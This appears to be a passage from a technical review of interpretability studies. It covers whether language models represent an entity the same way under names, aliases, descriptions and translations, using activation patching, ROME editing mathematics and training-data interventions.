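They replaced the state for $e_2$ after layer 5 with one that a different pair had produced for the same entity. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after this swap. The swap began to work as the model learned to answer new two-step questions, so different descriptions gradually came to produce interchangeable states. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise reports that patching bridge entities between questions almost never worked until the model could generalise.

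But these states did not give access to everything the model had learned under the entity's own token. The model learned some facts that appeared in training only as single-step facts, but it stayed near chance when a two-step question required one of them as its second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that for a single-step fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they had not learned to do for these facts.

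The model could answer such questions once the lower and upper halves shared their weights and the input passed through them twice. The second pass can process the description's state with the same weights that normally process a name. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested a model that also repeats its layers on chains of ten facts. Replacing an intermediate entity's state with one reached through a different relation preserved the answer in 98.3–99.5% of cases. Standard language models don't repeat their layers, so a description may produce a state that represents the right entity but that the remaining layers can't use for every fact.

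Models trained on "A is B" tend to fail on "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that models represent an entity inconsistently when they read it as a subject and when they predict it as an answer. A name in the prompt is read as a subject, but a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" is closer to the answer case, because the model has to work out who the singer is.

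The model may also skip the bridge entity for some facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate results in Llama 3 3B. When the task was to give the Spanish word for an English word's antonym, the English antonym clearly appeared in the middle of the computation. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. A second read-out gave broadly similar results. The model may have learned to connect such films directly to the directors' birth years, in which case the description never produces a state for the director.

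Longer questions can also depart from the step-by-step order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and found that in four-step questions, the last token could reveal the final answer before the subject revealed the first bridge entity. They did not see this reversal in two-step questions.

The reply is therefore reasonable, but it weakens the abstract-state account. If descriptions lead to a compatible state only at the end of the prompt, or only for some facts, the subject state is not the same for every way of referring to an entity, and the account is true of names at most. The reply also makes the account hard to test unless the experimenter decides in advance which layers and positions count, because the states might always match somewhere else.

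### From the description to the name and back

No published experiment seems to fully compare a description with a name. Dumas and colleagues copied states from words and had models define the inserted concepts, so the description was the output. Cárdenas Piepereit planned to patch a name's state into a prompt that asks for a description, but did not run the experiment. Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed a patch that comes closer, to correct errors in questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". It moves the state at the end of the description to the end of "The current CEO of", where a name would begin. Testing for a shared state would also require a patch from the name "Microsoft".

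A suitable target prompt would be "Bob Dylan was born in the city of". The experimenter would copy the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to the last token of "Dylan" and check whether the answer moves toward Saginaw, where Stevie Wonder was born. The effect of copying the state from "Stevie Wonder" would be the benchmark. "The singer of 'Thriller'" controls for the form of the description, and "the record label of 'Superstition'" controls for the song. If the state from the record label description moves the answer toward Saginaw as much as the state from the singer description, the model is probably using associations with the song.

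Because descriptions may take longer to resolve, the experimenter should try every combination of source and target layers, with the same number of attempts for each control. Another version would take the state from the last token of a question about the singer's mother. The source and target questions must be about different facts, or the copied state could already contain the answer.

The reverse patch would copy the state at the end of "Stevie Wonder" to the end of "Thriller" in "The birthplace of the singer of 'Thriller' is". If the name's state can replace the description's, the answer should change from Michael Jackson's birthplace, Gary, to Stevie Wonder's, Saginaw. The words "the singer of" could interfere, since they prompt the model to retrieve a singer when the inserted state already represents one. Blocking later tokens from attending to those words would reduce this problem.

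| Description to name | Name to description | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works at matching layers | Works | The two states are interchangeable |
| Works only from a later layer into an earlier one | Works | The description reaches a compatible state later |
| Works only from the last prompt token | Works | The model resolves the description at another position |
| Fails at every layer and position | Works | The model can use the name's state here, but the description doesn't produce it |
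| Fails at every layer and position | Fails, although patches between descriptions work | Names and descriptions have separate formats |

The facts need to be chosen as carefully as the controls. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first entity and final answer may have appeared together in the training data, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Here, that would mean avoiding facts about the singer that also appear in texts about "Superstition". As with "Germany" and "Германия", the most useful questions would be those that the model answers correctly when given the name but not when given the description, even though it can identify the singer from the description when asked.

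## The same name in a differently worded question

Under all three accounts, a subject state should still work when the name stays the same and only the question changes, so success alone doesn't distinguish them. The share of the effect that carries over is more informative, because the state at a name can depend on the words before it. If it depended on them heavily, it would represent something like "France, in a question about capitals" rather than just France.

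Comparing word orders gives a rough estimate of how much the state at a name depends on the question. In "Given France, its capital is", the name comes before the relation, so the model computes the same subject state for any relation that follows. In "The capital of France is", the state at "France" may already contain information about capitals. Wang and Xu used both orders when they copied subject states from prompts about unrelated relations. Averaged over six relations, the copied state gave the same answer as the typed name in 96.5% of cases when the name came first and 94.6% when the relation came first. A different relation before the name therefore seems to reduce agreement by only about two percentage points.

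However, Wang and Xu tested only facts that the models recalled correctly, and compared only the first token of the answer. The correct token can remain the most likely even if the copied state has lost much of its effect.

### From SLIB to JDeveloper

Chen and colleagues measured the size of the effect. In one of their examples, the target question is "What is the name of SLIB's developer?", where SLIB is a piece of software. Replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper", another piece of software, makes "Oracle Corporation" the right answer. They tested whether a change recorded in a different question can have the same effect while the target question still contains "SLIB".

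1. The model reads a source question, such as "What programming language was used to write SLIB?", once with each name. The experimenters subtract one set of hidden states from the other, halfway through the network:

$$\Delta = H(\text{source, JDeveloper}) - H(\text{source, SLIB}).$$

2. They combine the changes from two source questions, line them up with the tokens of the target question, and add the result to the target's own states at the same depth.
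3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenters compare the outcome with that of typing "JDeveloper" in the target question.

Adding a change to a state differs slightly from copying a state, but the average error was almost the same when Chen and colleagues replaced the states at the name instead.

The outcome is a contrast between two complete answers. JDeveloper is written in Java, so for the question about the developer the contrast is

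$$c = \log P(\text{Oracle Corporation}) - \log P(\text{Java}).$$

If typing the new name changes $c$ by $\delta c$ and the transferred change predicts $\widehat{\delta c}$, the error is $|\widehat{\delta c} - \delta c|$. Without any transfer, the error is simply $|\delta c|$. The share of error removed is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } |\widehat{\delta c} - \delta c|}{\text{mean of } |\delta c|}.$$

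Suppose typing "JDeveloper" raises $c$ by 4 and the transferred change raises it by 3. The transfer reduces the error from 4 to 1, removing 75% of it. Raising $c$ by 5 would also score 75%, and lowering it would score below zero. If we checked only which answer the change favours, the transfer would count as a complete success.

Across 140 target questions, the transfer removed 45% of the error in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 49% in Llama-3.2-1B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B. Results were similar in larger models from the same families, at 51%, 46% and 14%. Transferring a change recorded for two other entities, such as from Apache Derby to OpenLayers, increased the error relative to no transfer in all three small models. The effect therefore depends on the entity and doesn't result just from disturbing the model.

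These figures measure how the name changes the relative probability of two unlikely strings, not how often the models recall a fact correctly. In the small models, the scored answers typically had a combined probability of about 1 in 40,000 or less, so the models would rarely have given them in exactly that form.

Gemma's figures are low mostly because the first experiments left out the special beginning-of-sequence token that Llama and Gemma normally receive before the text. Attention heads often put much of their weight on the first token when they have little else to attend to, and Gemma 2 models work poorly without the beginning-of-sequence token. Restoring it, with no other change, raised the share from 22% to 68% in Gemma-2-2B and from 14% to 65% in Gemma-2-9B. On two further sets of entities, the share was 58–69%.

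The token also increased the effect of typing the new name, so the shares with and without it are not strictly comparable. Llama depended on the token much less. The share rose from 49% to 57% in the small model and fell from 46% to 41% in the larger one.

### A shift that both questions share

Some of the transferred effect may not depend on the question. The name "JDeveloper" could make "Oracle Corporation" more probable than "Java" in any question, because the two names often appear together. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each pair of names in two target questions, one about the developer and one about the programming language. In each question, the contrast is positive when the model gives the higher probability to that question's answer.

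If $\delta c_1$ and $\delta c_2$ are the changes in the two contrasts, then

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta c_1 + \delta c_2) \quad\text{and}\quad h = \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta c_1 - \delta c_2).$$

Here $s$ is the part specific to the relation asked about, and $h$ is the shift common to both questions. For example, suppose the new name changes the first contrast by +5 and the second by −3. "Oracle Corporation" then rises relative to "Java" in both questions, so the common shift is large ($h = 4$) and the relation-specific part is small ($s = 1$).

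The real data looked similar. The relation-specific part accounted for only 9–38% of the variation in the effect of typing the new name. In the three small models, without the beginning-of-sequence token, the transfer removed 34–62% of the error in the common shift. The error in the relation-specific part fell by 9% in Qwen and rose by 11% in Llama and 10% in Gemma, but none of these three changes was clearly different from zero. Llama's 49% therefore mostly reflects a general association between names.

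The transfer worked better in some other models and formats. It removed half of the relation-specific error in Qwen2.5-7B, and 36% and 49% in the two Gemma models with their first token restored. In Llama-3.1-8B it removed 20% without the first token but only 3% with it.

A general association is weak evidence for an entity state, since a model could learn it from word statistics alone. In a further experiment that gives better evidence, Chen and colleagues recorded the change in prompts that ask for no particular fact, such as "Tell me about SLIB." They then added the same change at the name in both target questions. If the model's output for each question moves toward that question's answer, the difference between the outputs must come from how the model processes each question.

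The transfer reduced the relation-specific error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. In all six models, it reduced the error more than random changes or changes recorded for other entities did. The effect was smallest in Llama-3.2-1B, where it would not be statistically significant after correcting for all 223 tests in the study. We would expect these results if the state at a name makes several facts available and the question selects one of them.

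### Patches at the name and at the end of the prompt

Agarwal compared patches at the entity's token with patches at the last token of the prompt. The source and target prompts had the same relation but different entities, and came from eight families, including capitals, plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols. In early and middle layers, 90–100% of the patches at the entity's token succeeded, compared with about 2% of those at the last token.

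In late layers the pattern reverses. Patches at the last token succeed in 88–97% of cases, and patches at the entity's token almost always fail. The switch comes at layers 20–22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, but not until layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. A rewording test at a fixed depth could therefore probe a layer before the switch in one model and after it in another.

These patches kept the relation the same, so they don't test whether a subject state works in a different question. Another of Agarwal's experiments tests this indirectly by copying the last-token state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. In middle layers, the copied state acted as a function vector, and the model usually answered "French". *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that early states at the last token carry only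 the relation and can be moved to other facts.

The state at a name contains more than the information needed to answer the question before it. The model formed its state for "France" after reading "The capital of", yet later layers could extract the language from it. At the best layer in each model, this happened in 79–86% of cases, and the model gave the receiving prompt's original answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%.

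### A fact that disappears when the wording changes

Even if the subject state is portable, a model can fail when the wording changes. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* produced such failures deliberately, mainly in Pythia-410M. The researchers invented 2,000 countries with capitals and trained two copies of the model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both learned the other 1,000 facts from the same statements, in the form "The capital of X is Y."

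Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts tested. The copy trained only on statements got none right when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", while the other got 97.7%. Making the second stage four times as long did not help the statement-only copy.

The researchers then tried to repair the failure by patching, which meant copying the state at the last token of the successful prompt to the last token of the failing one. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Patching at the country's name instead left accuracy at zero in every layer tested, from 0 to 6. The reverse patch, from the failing prompt into the successful one, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

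A control makes the diagnosis much more convincing. Accuracy was still 95.1% when the copied last-token state came from a prompt about a different country, and 94.6% when it came from a question about currencies. Neither state can contain the capital of X, so the model must have retrieved it from its own state for X in the failing prompt. The fault was at the end of that prompt, where the model had not learned to retrieve a capital after a colon.

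A similar intervention during training supports this. While the model learned the new facts from statements, the researchers shifted its last-token state toward the state that other wordings produce. Afterwards, with no intervention, it completed "The capital of X:" correctly for 94.3% of the facts, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training on the same sentences.

The copy trained only on statements also failed on "X's capital is" (3.9%), but the cause is less certain. The researchers argue that retrieval depends on how many of the prompt's final words match the training sentence. But all three of their wordings that share only the final "is" also put the country before the word "capital", while the training statements about capitals always put "The capital of" first. The state at X might therefore lack something when those words don't come before it, which would mean the subject state does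 depend on context. Order can't be the whole explanation, since "The chief city in X is" also did badly (8.5%). Copying the state at X from the training sentence into "X's capital is" would help separate the two causes.

The setting is artificial, and the failure is less severe in some models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained the same way only on statements, answered the list form correctly 60.3% of the time. Earlier training on facts requested in many ways probably makes a model fail less often.

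### Memorised facts that a second question needs

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) also studied facts that a model has learned but can't use. They found that patching at the entity helped most. They fine-tuned Qwen and LLaMA models on biomedical and academic facts, for instance that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question combined these facts by asking which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos. The models recalled over 97% of the single facts but answered only 5–18% of the combined questions correctly.

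Dai and colleagues copied the state at the named entity from one layer to another within the same question. Accuracy rose to 18–54% with the most effective layers. Patching at the entity gave a mean score of 0.64, compared with 0.40 at the end-of-sequence token, 0.20 at the words for the relation and 0.14 at a random position. States from unrelated facts helped much less than the right ones. In the three Qwen models, they raised accuracy on the biomedical questions to 15–19%, compared with 44–54% for the right states.

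This is compatible with the result with invented capitals, because the models failed at different tasks. A reworded question about a capital still needs only one fact, and the state at the country's name could already supply it. The combined question needs a second fact about an unnamed entity, so the model has to find IGFBP3 early enough to look up the drug. The patches also differed, since Dai and colleagues moved a state between layers, whereas the patches at the country's name replaced a state with one from the same layer of another prompt. Dai and colleagues' result suggests that the entity's state had the necessary information in some layers, but not in the middle layers where the model needed it.

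They also copied the entity's state from the question the model had memorised into the combined question. Roughly the same pairs of layers worked, so the state remained useful in a question with a different purpose. Choosing the best layers after seeing the results makes the gains look larger, but the control with unrelated facts suggests most of the effect is real.

### How much the state depends on the question

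The transfers from SLIB to JDeveloper left much of the error in place. Most of that remaining error probably has a cause other than the state at a name depending heavily on the question.

Chen and colleagues also recorded the change caused by typing the new name into the target question itself, and added it back only at the name's tokens. Because the question stays the same, wording can't explain anything this patch fails to reproduce. The table shows the share of error removed by changes at the name's tokens, halfway through each model. These runs matched the name's tokens one to one and gave Llama and Gemma their usual first token.

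| Model | Reworded question, same relation | Different relation | No particular fact | Target question itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.3% | 35.9% | 35.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2% | 40.7% | 39.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.5% | 52.9% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | 37.7% | not reported | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.9% | 53.9% | 53.3% | 58.0% |

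Even the target's own change removes only 32–58% of the error. By this depth, tokens after the name have already picked up information about the old entity, which a patch at the name can't remove. Agarwal's high success rates in middle layers are compatible with this, because part of the full effect can be enough to change the answer.

It is fairer to compare the last column with the others. A change taken from a question about a different relation worked 85–96% as well as the target's own change. In most of the models, a change taken from a reworded question about the same relation worked hardly any better than that.

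The relation mattered more when the transfer included the tokens after the name. In that case, a source question about the same relation removed 4 to 26 percentage points more of the error than a question about a different relation. This suggests that most of the dependence on the question lies outside the subject state, which is consistent with the failures after "- Capital of X:".

The remaining gap is small but appears in all six models. Changes from a different relation did worse than the target's own change by 2 to 7 points at half depth and by 4 to 10 points at a quarter depth. Chen and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and each figure comes from only 35 groups of questions. Still, the gap is evidence against a subject state that is fully independent of context, as are the states that Niwa and colleagues found to vary with the year in the prompt. The gap is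 equally evidence against a lookup that uses only the tokens of the name.

The abstract-state account requires the state for "JDeveloper" to work in questions other than the one that produced it, and a failure to do so would be strong evidence against the account. But a lookup that ignored context would produce a state that transfers just as well, and these experiments can't show whether the model would reach the same state from any other name.

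## Whether a fact learned or edited under one name is available under another

Asking a model for facts about Pelé using only his rarely used birth name is a simple test of whether it connects the two names. The test needs no access to internal states, so researchers can run it on thousands of names. Editing a fact or controlling the training text gives stronger evidence.

### The same fact asked under another name

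In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida and colleagues built a dataset called RedirectQA from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Wikipedia's editors label many of these pages by the kind of name they contain, and the researchers kept 33 labels that mark real variants of a name. The dataset has 15,888 pairs of questions about 14,672 facts. Both questions in a pair ask for the same fact, but one uses the article's title and the other uses the name from the redirect page.

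| Kind of name | Example | Number of names | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 | Highest |
| Typical errors | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | Usually in between |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 | Lowest |

Some names have more than one label, so the numbers add up to more than 15,888. The 13 models included Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini. A model is consistent on a pair if it answers both questions correctly or both incorrectly. The models had particular trouble with initialisms such as "NYT" and did better with long versions of a name, perhaps because these keep some of its words. Larger models in a family were often more consistent, but none was fully consistent. Rewording the questions gave much the same pattern.

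This measure can make a model look better than it is, because two wrong answers count as consistent. A pilot experiment with Pythia-12B, on similar pairs from another dataset, gives the full breakdown:

| | Right with the usual name | Wrong with the usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong with the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model was consistent on 76% of the pairs, but it got most of those wrong under both names. Of the 7,106 facts it got right with the usual name, it got only 60% right with the other name. For facts it missed with the usual name, the figure was 8%, so success with one name is associated with success with the other. Part of this association may come from facts that are easy to guess under any name.

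Some of the losses come from ambiguous names rather than a missing link between names. RedirectQA includes 977 surnames and 395 given names, and a model may reasonably take a surname to mean somebody else. Ambiguity may also explain the 608 cases in the opposite direction. For example, Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, an ordinary Spanish name that many people could have, but the right one for his more distinctive nickname, "Pepillo II".

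### Rare names of famous people

If a model stored facts entirely separately for each name, its answers about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" would depend on how often it had read that name, not on how often it had read "Pelé". Nishida and colleagues tested this prediction in the ten models whose training text is public. They used a program that links mentions in text to Wikipedia entries to count how often each name occurred (name frequency) and how often the entity occurred under any of its names (entity frequency). After excluding names the program never found, they had about 4,300 fact-name pairs.

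The two frequencies are related, because a famous person's names all tend to be common. A partial correlation separates them. If $E$ is the logarithm of entity frequency, $N$ the logarithm of name frequency and $A$ the accuracy, then

$$\rho(E,A\mid N)=\frac{\rho_{EA}-\rho_{EN}\,\rho_{NA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{EN}^2)(1-\rho_{NA}^2)}}.$$

This is the correlation between entity frequency and accuracy after subtracting what name frequency predicts about each. In effect, it compares equally common names of more and less famous entities.

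| Model and names | Entity frequency, controlling for name frequency | Name frequency, controlling for entity frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, usual names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other names | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, usual names | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other names | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For the other names, the correlation with entity frequency was positive and statistically significant in all ten models. A rare name for a famous person therefore works better than an equally rare name for an obscure person. Wholly separate memories for each name can't produce this, because reading "Pelé" more often wouldn't help with the birth name. But name frequency also had its own effect in eight of the ten models, so the memories don't seem to be completely shared either.

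The effects are small. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The argument also depends on accurate counts of each name's mentions. If the program misses many mentions of a rare name, entity frequency may partly reflect how common that name really was, and a correlation could appear even if the model stores facts separately for each name. The result held in all ten models when the researchers kept only names with more than ten mentions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

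Even with perfect counts, correlations would not reveal the mechanism. Both names could lead to the same internal state, or articles about famous people could state more facts next to each of their names, so that the model learns more of the facts separately under each name.

Asking the model directly whether two names refer to the same entity doesn't settle this. Pythia-12B answered yes for 33% of true pairs, such as "NYT" and "The New York Times", and for 29% of false ones. It answered yes about as often for initialisms as for long names, although it did much worse with initialisms on the questions about facts. Pythia-12B has no chat training, so it may just be bad at yes-or-no questions.

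### How far a rank-one edit reaches

Editing a false fact into a model avoids the problem that the model may have learned a fact separately under each name. If an experimenter edits a model to output that Pelé played basketball, the model can't have learned this from training text that used his birth name. Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test their account of where facts are stored. ROME's equations give an exact condition for an edit made under one name to carry over to another.

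ROME changes only the second matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP. The key $k$ is the vector of all the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of the name, and the value is the MLP's output $Wk$. By contrast, each neuron has its own key in the key-value reading described earlier. The key $k_*$ for "Pelé" is the average of $k$ over 50 short random texts that end with the name. An optimiser then finds a value $v_*$ such that the model answers "basketball" when the MLP outputs $v_*$ at the name's last token.

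The edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that "Pelé" now produces $v_*$. This requires

$$\Delta k_* = r, \qquad r = v_* - Wk_* .$$

Many matrices satisfy this condition. ROME picks the one that changes the output for ordinary text least, which means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta k\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top), \qquad C=\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of keys, the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of text without subtracting the mean. Adding the condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $2\Delta C=\lambda k_*^\top$. Every row of $\Delta$ is therefore a multiple of $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, and the condition $\Delta k_*=r$ fixes the scale:

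$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Now let $k'$ be the key that the birth name produces in the same layer. The edit changes the output there by

$$\Delta k' = \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The second name receives the same vector $r$ as the first, multiplied by $\alpha$, so the edit applies to it fully at $\alpha=1$ and not at all at $\alpha=0$.

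The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to neurons that are active for almost everything. Suppose an MLP has three neurons and the first is strongly active on most text, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 100, 1 and 1. If "Pelé" has the key $k_*=(10,2,0)$, then $C^{-1}k_*=(0.1,2,0)$ and the denominator is $1+4=5$. The table gives two possible keys for the birth name and one for another footballer.

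| Name | Key | Cosine similarity to "Pelé" | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth name, partly sharing Pelé's neuron | $(10,1,2)$ | 0.98 | $(1+2)/5=0.6$ |
| Birth name, not sharing it | $(10,0,2)$ | 0.96 | $(1+0)/5=0.2$ |
| Diego Maradona | $(10,0,1)$ | 0.98 | $(1+0)/5=0.2$ |

All three keys are almost the same as Pelé's by cosine similarity, but only the first birth-name key receives more of the edit than Maradona's does. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 is not evidence of a link here, because an unrelated person's name gives a value just as high.

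If early layers map two names to the same state, their keys in the edited layer will be similar and $\alpha$ will be close to 1. Both the abstract-state account and many-to-one lookup predict this for an edit placed above the layers that recognise the names. Under token-keyed lookup, $\alpha$ should be no higher for an alias than for an unrelated person's name. A low value could also mean that the names reach the same state only above the edited layer, so it would make sense to compute $\alpha$ for pairs of aliases at every layer. This requires only the keys and $C$, with no editing.

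An edit can also change the answer under a second name when $\alpha$ is fairly low. Suppose $r$ moves the logit difference between the new and old answers from −6 to +9, and later layers respond in proportion. The new answer then has the higher logit under the second name whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.4. The share of successful edits is therefore a rougher measure than $\alpha$.

### Edits tested with aliases

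Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the model must then name the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on such alias questions was at least 86.8% in every setting, using ROME and two other editing methods on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

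Edits carried over to descriptions much less often. After the same edit, the model should also give the new sibling when asked about "the founder of Paisley Park Records", since Prince founded the label. GPT-2 XL answered 38% of such questions correctly when edited with ROME, and 39% and 14% with the other two methods.

Newer methods show a larger contrast between aliases and descriptions. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to popular entities. The SUIT method and AlphaEdit, which limits changes to directions that existing keys hardly use, both scored 100% on aliases and 0% on descriptions. MEMIT, an extension of ROME for editing many facts at once, scored 13% on aliases. It preserved only 7% of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with 100% for the other two methods, so its low alias score probably reflects a general failure of the edits.

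These alias scores are weaker evidence that the names share a state than they look, because "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the edited name, and this alone could explain the success. The state at "Prince" is the same in "The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is" as in "The sibling of Prince is", since "Roger Nelson" comes later. The edited layer therefore adds the same vector there, and later positions can attend to it, so the edit would work even in a model that had never connected the two names.

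Cohen and colleagues don't give a separate score for aliases that share no tokens with the edited name. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still illustrates the test with "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson", so an edited model could pass because both names contain "Prince". One could check for this by asking the edited model for the sibling of Prince William. If it names Nicholas Carminowe again, the edit is tied to the word "Prince" and not to the musician.

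The design of RippleEdits also made the alias test easier. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This leaves out many of the names that cause errors in RedirectQA, where the model knows a fact under only one name. The edits were also often too broad. After an edit, GPT-2 XL still correctly answered only 34–39% of questions about the subject's other attributes, such as Prince's mother. An edit that makes the model give the new answer to many questions will score well on aliases even if the model doesn't connect the alias with the edited name.

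A failure with an alias can also be misleading, because an edit may fail even for the original name when the sentence is different. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes edits made with a variant of MEMIT that stopped working when the request for the fact was phrased as an instruction. The new wording had moved the activations too far from those used in the edit. Tests should therefore compare the alias with the edited name in the same new sentence.

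### English edits tested in other languages

Translated names share no tokens if the languages use different scripts. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured $\alpha$ between English and four other languages. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English, then tested in each language whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table shows their results for CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts.

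| Language of the test | $\alpha$ for ROME, layer 20 | Success with ROME | Success with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 50.8% | 97.0% |
| German | 0.212 | 72.6% | 89.6% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 49.6% | 58.7% |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 46.7% | 54.1% |

ROME's success rates are hard to interpret because its English edits worked less often in English than in German. AlphaEdit's results are clearer. Most of the effect reached German, and much less reached the other languages. Even its success rates of 54–59% in Chinese, Hindi and Urdu may reflect little transfer, because if the model barely knows a fact in Urdu, for example, the false answer can be more probable than the true one before any edit.

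The $\alpha$ for German is low considering that many names are spelled the same in German and English. The words around the name probably affect the keys as well.

To judge the other values, we need to know how far an edit reaches unrelated subjects. Verma and colleagues report something close to this for MEMIT, which they applied to 50 facts at a time. They divided the edits' overall reach to the wrong subjects by their reach to the right ones. Because the measure adds up squares and there are 49 wrong subjects for every right one, an edit that reached all 50 equally would give a ratio of $\sqrt{49}=7$. The ratio was 4–5 for German but 8–20 for Hindi and Urdu, so in those two languages an English edit typically reached a wrong subject more strongly than the right one.

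This is fairly strong evidence that an entity's English and Hindi names have not merged in the keys of the edited layers. It need not conflict with the finding that an English function vector works on subjects named in other languages, because attention heads may read a part of the state that has little influence on these keys. Verma and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared representations.

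They also tried to make the keys more similar by training layers 16 to 25 to produce similar states for the same subject in different languages. This raised $\alpha$ to 0.86 for German and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for the other languages. But ROME's success rate rose clearly only in Urdu (from 46.7% to 59.2%) and Chinese (from 33.6% to 39.5%). It stayed the same in Hindi and fell by 11 percentage points in German.

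The reason seems to lie in the value. An English edit can only add a multiple of its own vector $r_1$, while an edit made in Hindi adds a different vector $r_2$. Verma and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$r_2=\gamma r_1+r_2^{\perp}.$$

In all four languages, the part at right angles was about 0.9 times as long as $r_1$ or longer, and no value of $\alpha$ can produce it. This doesn't mean that the model stores the fact separately in Hindi, because the Hindi edit has to produce a Hindi word, and an optimiser can find many different vectors that give the same answer.

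Better transfer between similar languages could again be due to shared spelling. Verma and colleagues cite *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), which found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits propagate across languages. Its example is an English edit about where Carl Sagan worked, tested with a Spanish question. As in the Anna Faris example, the name is spelled the same in both languages, so the example doesn't test a second name.

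Poorly written prompts can also make a model seem to lack a fact. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, replaced often ungrammatical prompts assembled from translated parts with translations of whole sentences. The share of facts that Llama-2-7B ranked first rose from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian. The form of the subject's name mattered much less, as writing Russian names in their natural order instead of surname first raised the score by only 1 to 6 points.

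### Persian names and facts learned in English

Editing changes a model in an unusual way, so it may not show how names become linked in ordinary training. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled the training text instead. They took a small model (572 million parameters) trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, in which names share no letters with their English forms. They mixed in some English so that the model would not forget what it knew.

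The test covers 500 facts about 437 subjects. For each fact, the model has to prefer the right answer over four wrong ones chosen to be plausible, such as other large cities of the same country for a capital. Native speakers wrote the Persian sentences, which avoids the problem with translated templates. The versions of the model differ in what the researchers removed from the Persian text:

| Persian training text | Accuracy on Persian statements | Accuracy on Persian questions |
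|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | 25.4% | 24.3% |
| Complete | 46.2% | 36.4% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 45.3% | 36.0% |

Each figure is an average over five wordings. Guessing would score 20%, but the English model is a better baseline because it scores about 25% without having learned Persian.

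Removing other text had almost no effect, so the other versions scored lower because they lacked the missing information, not because they had less text.

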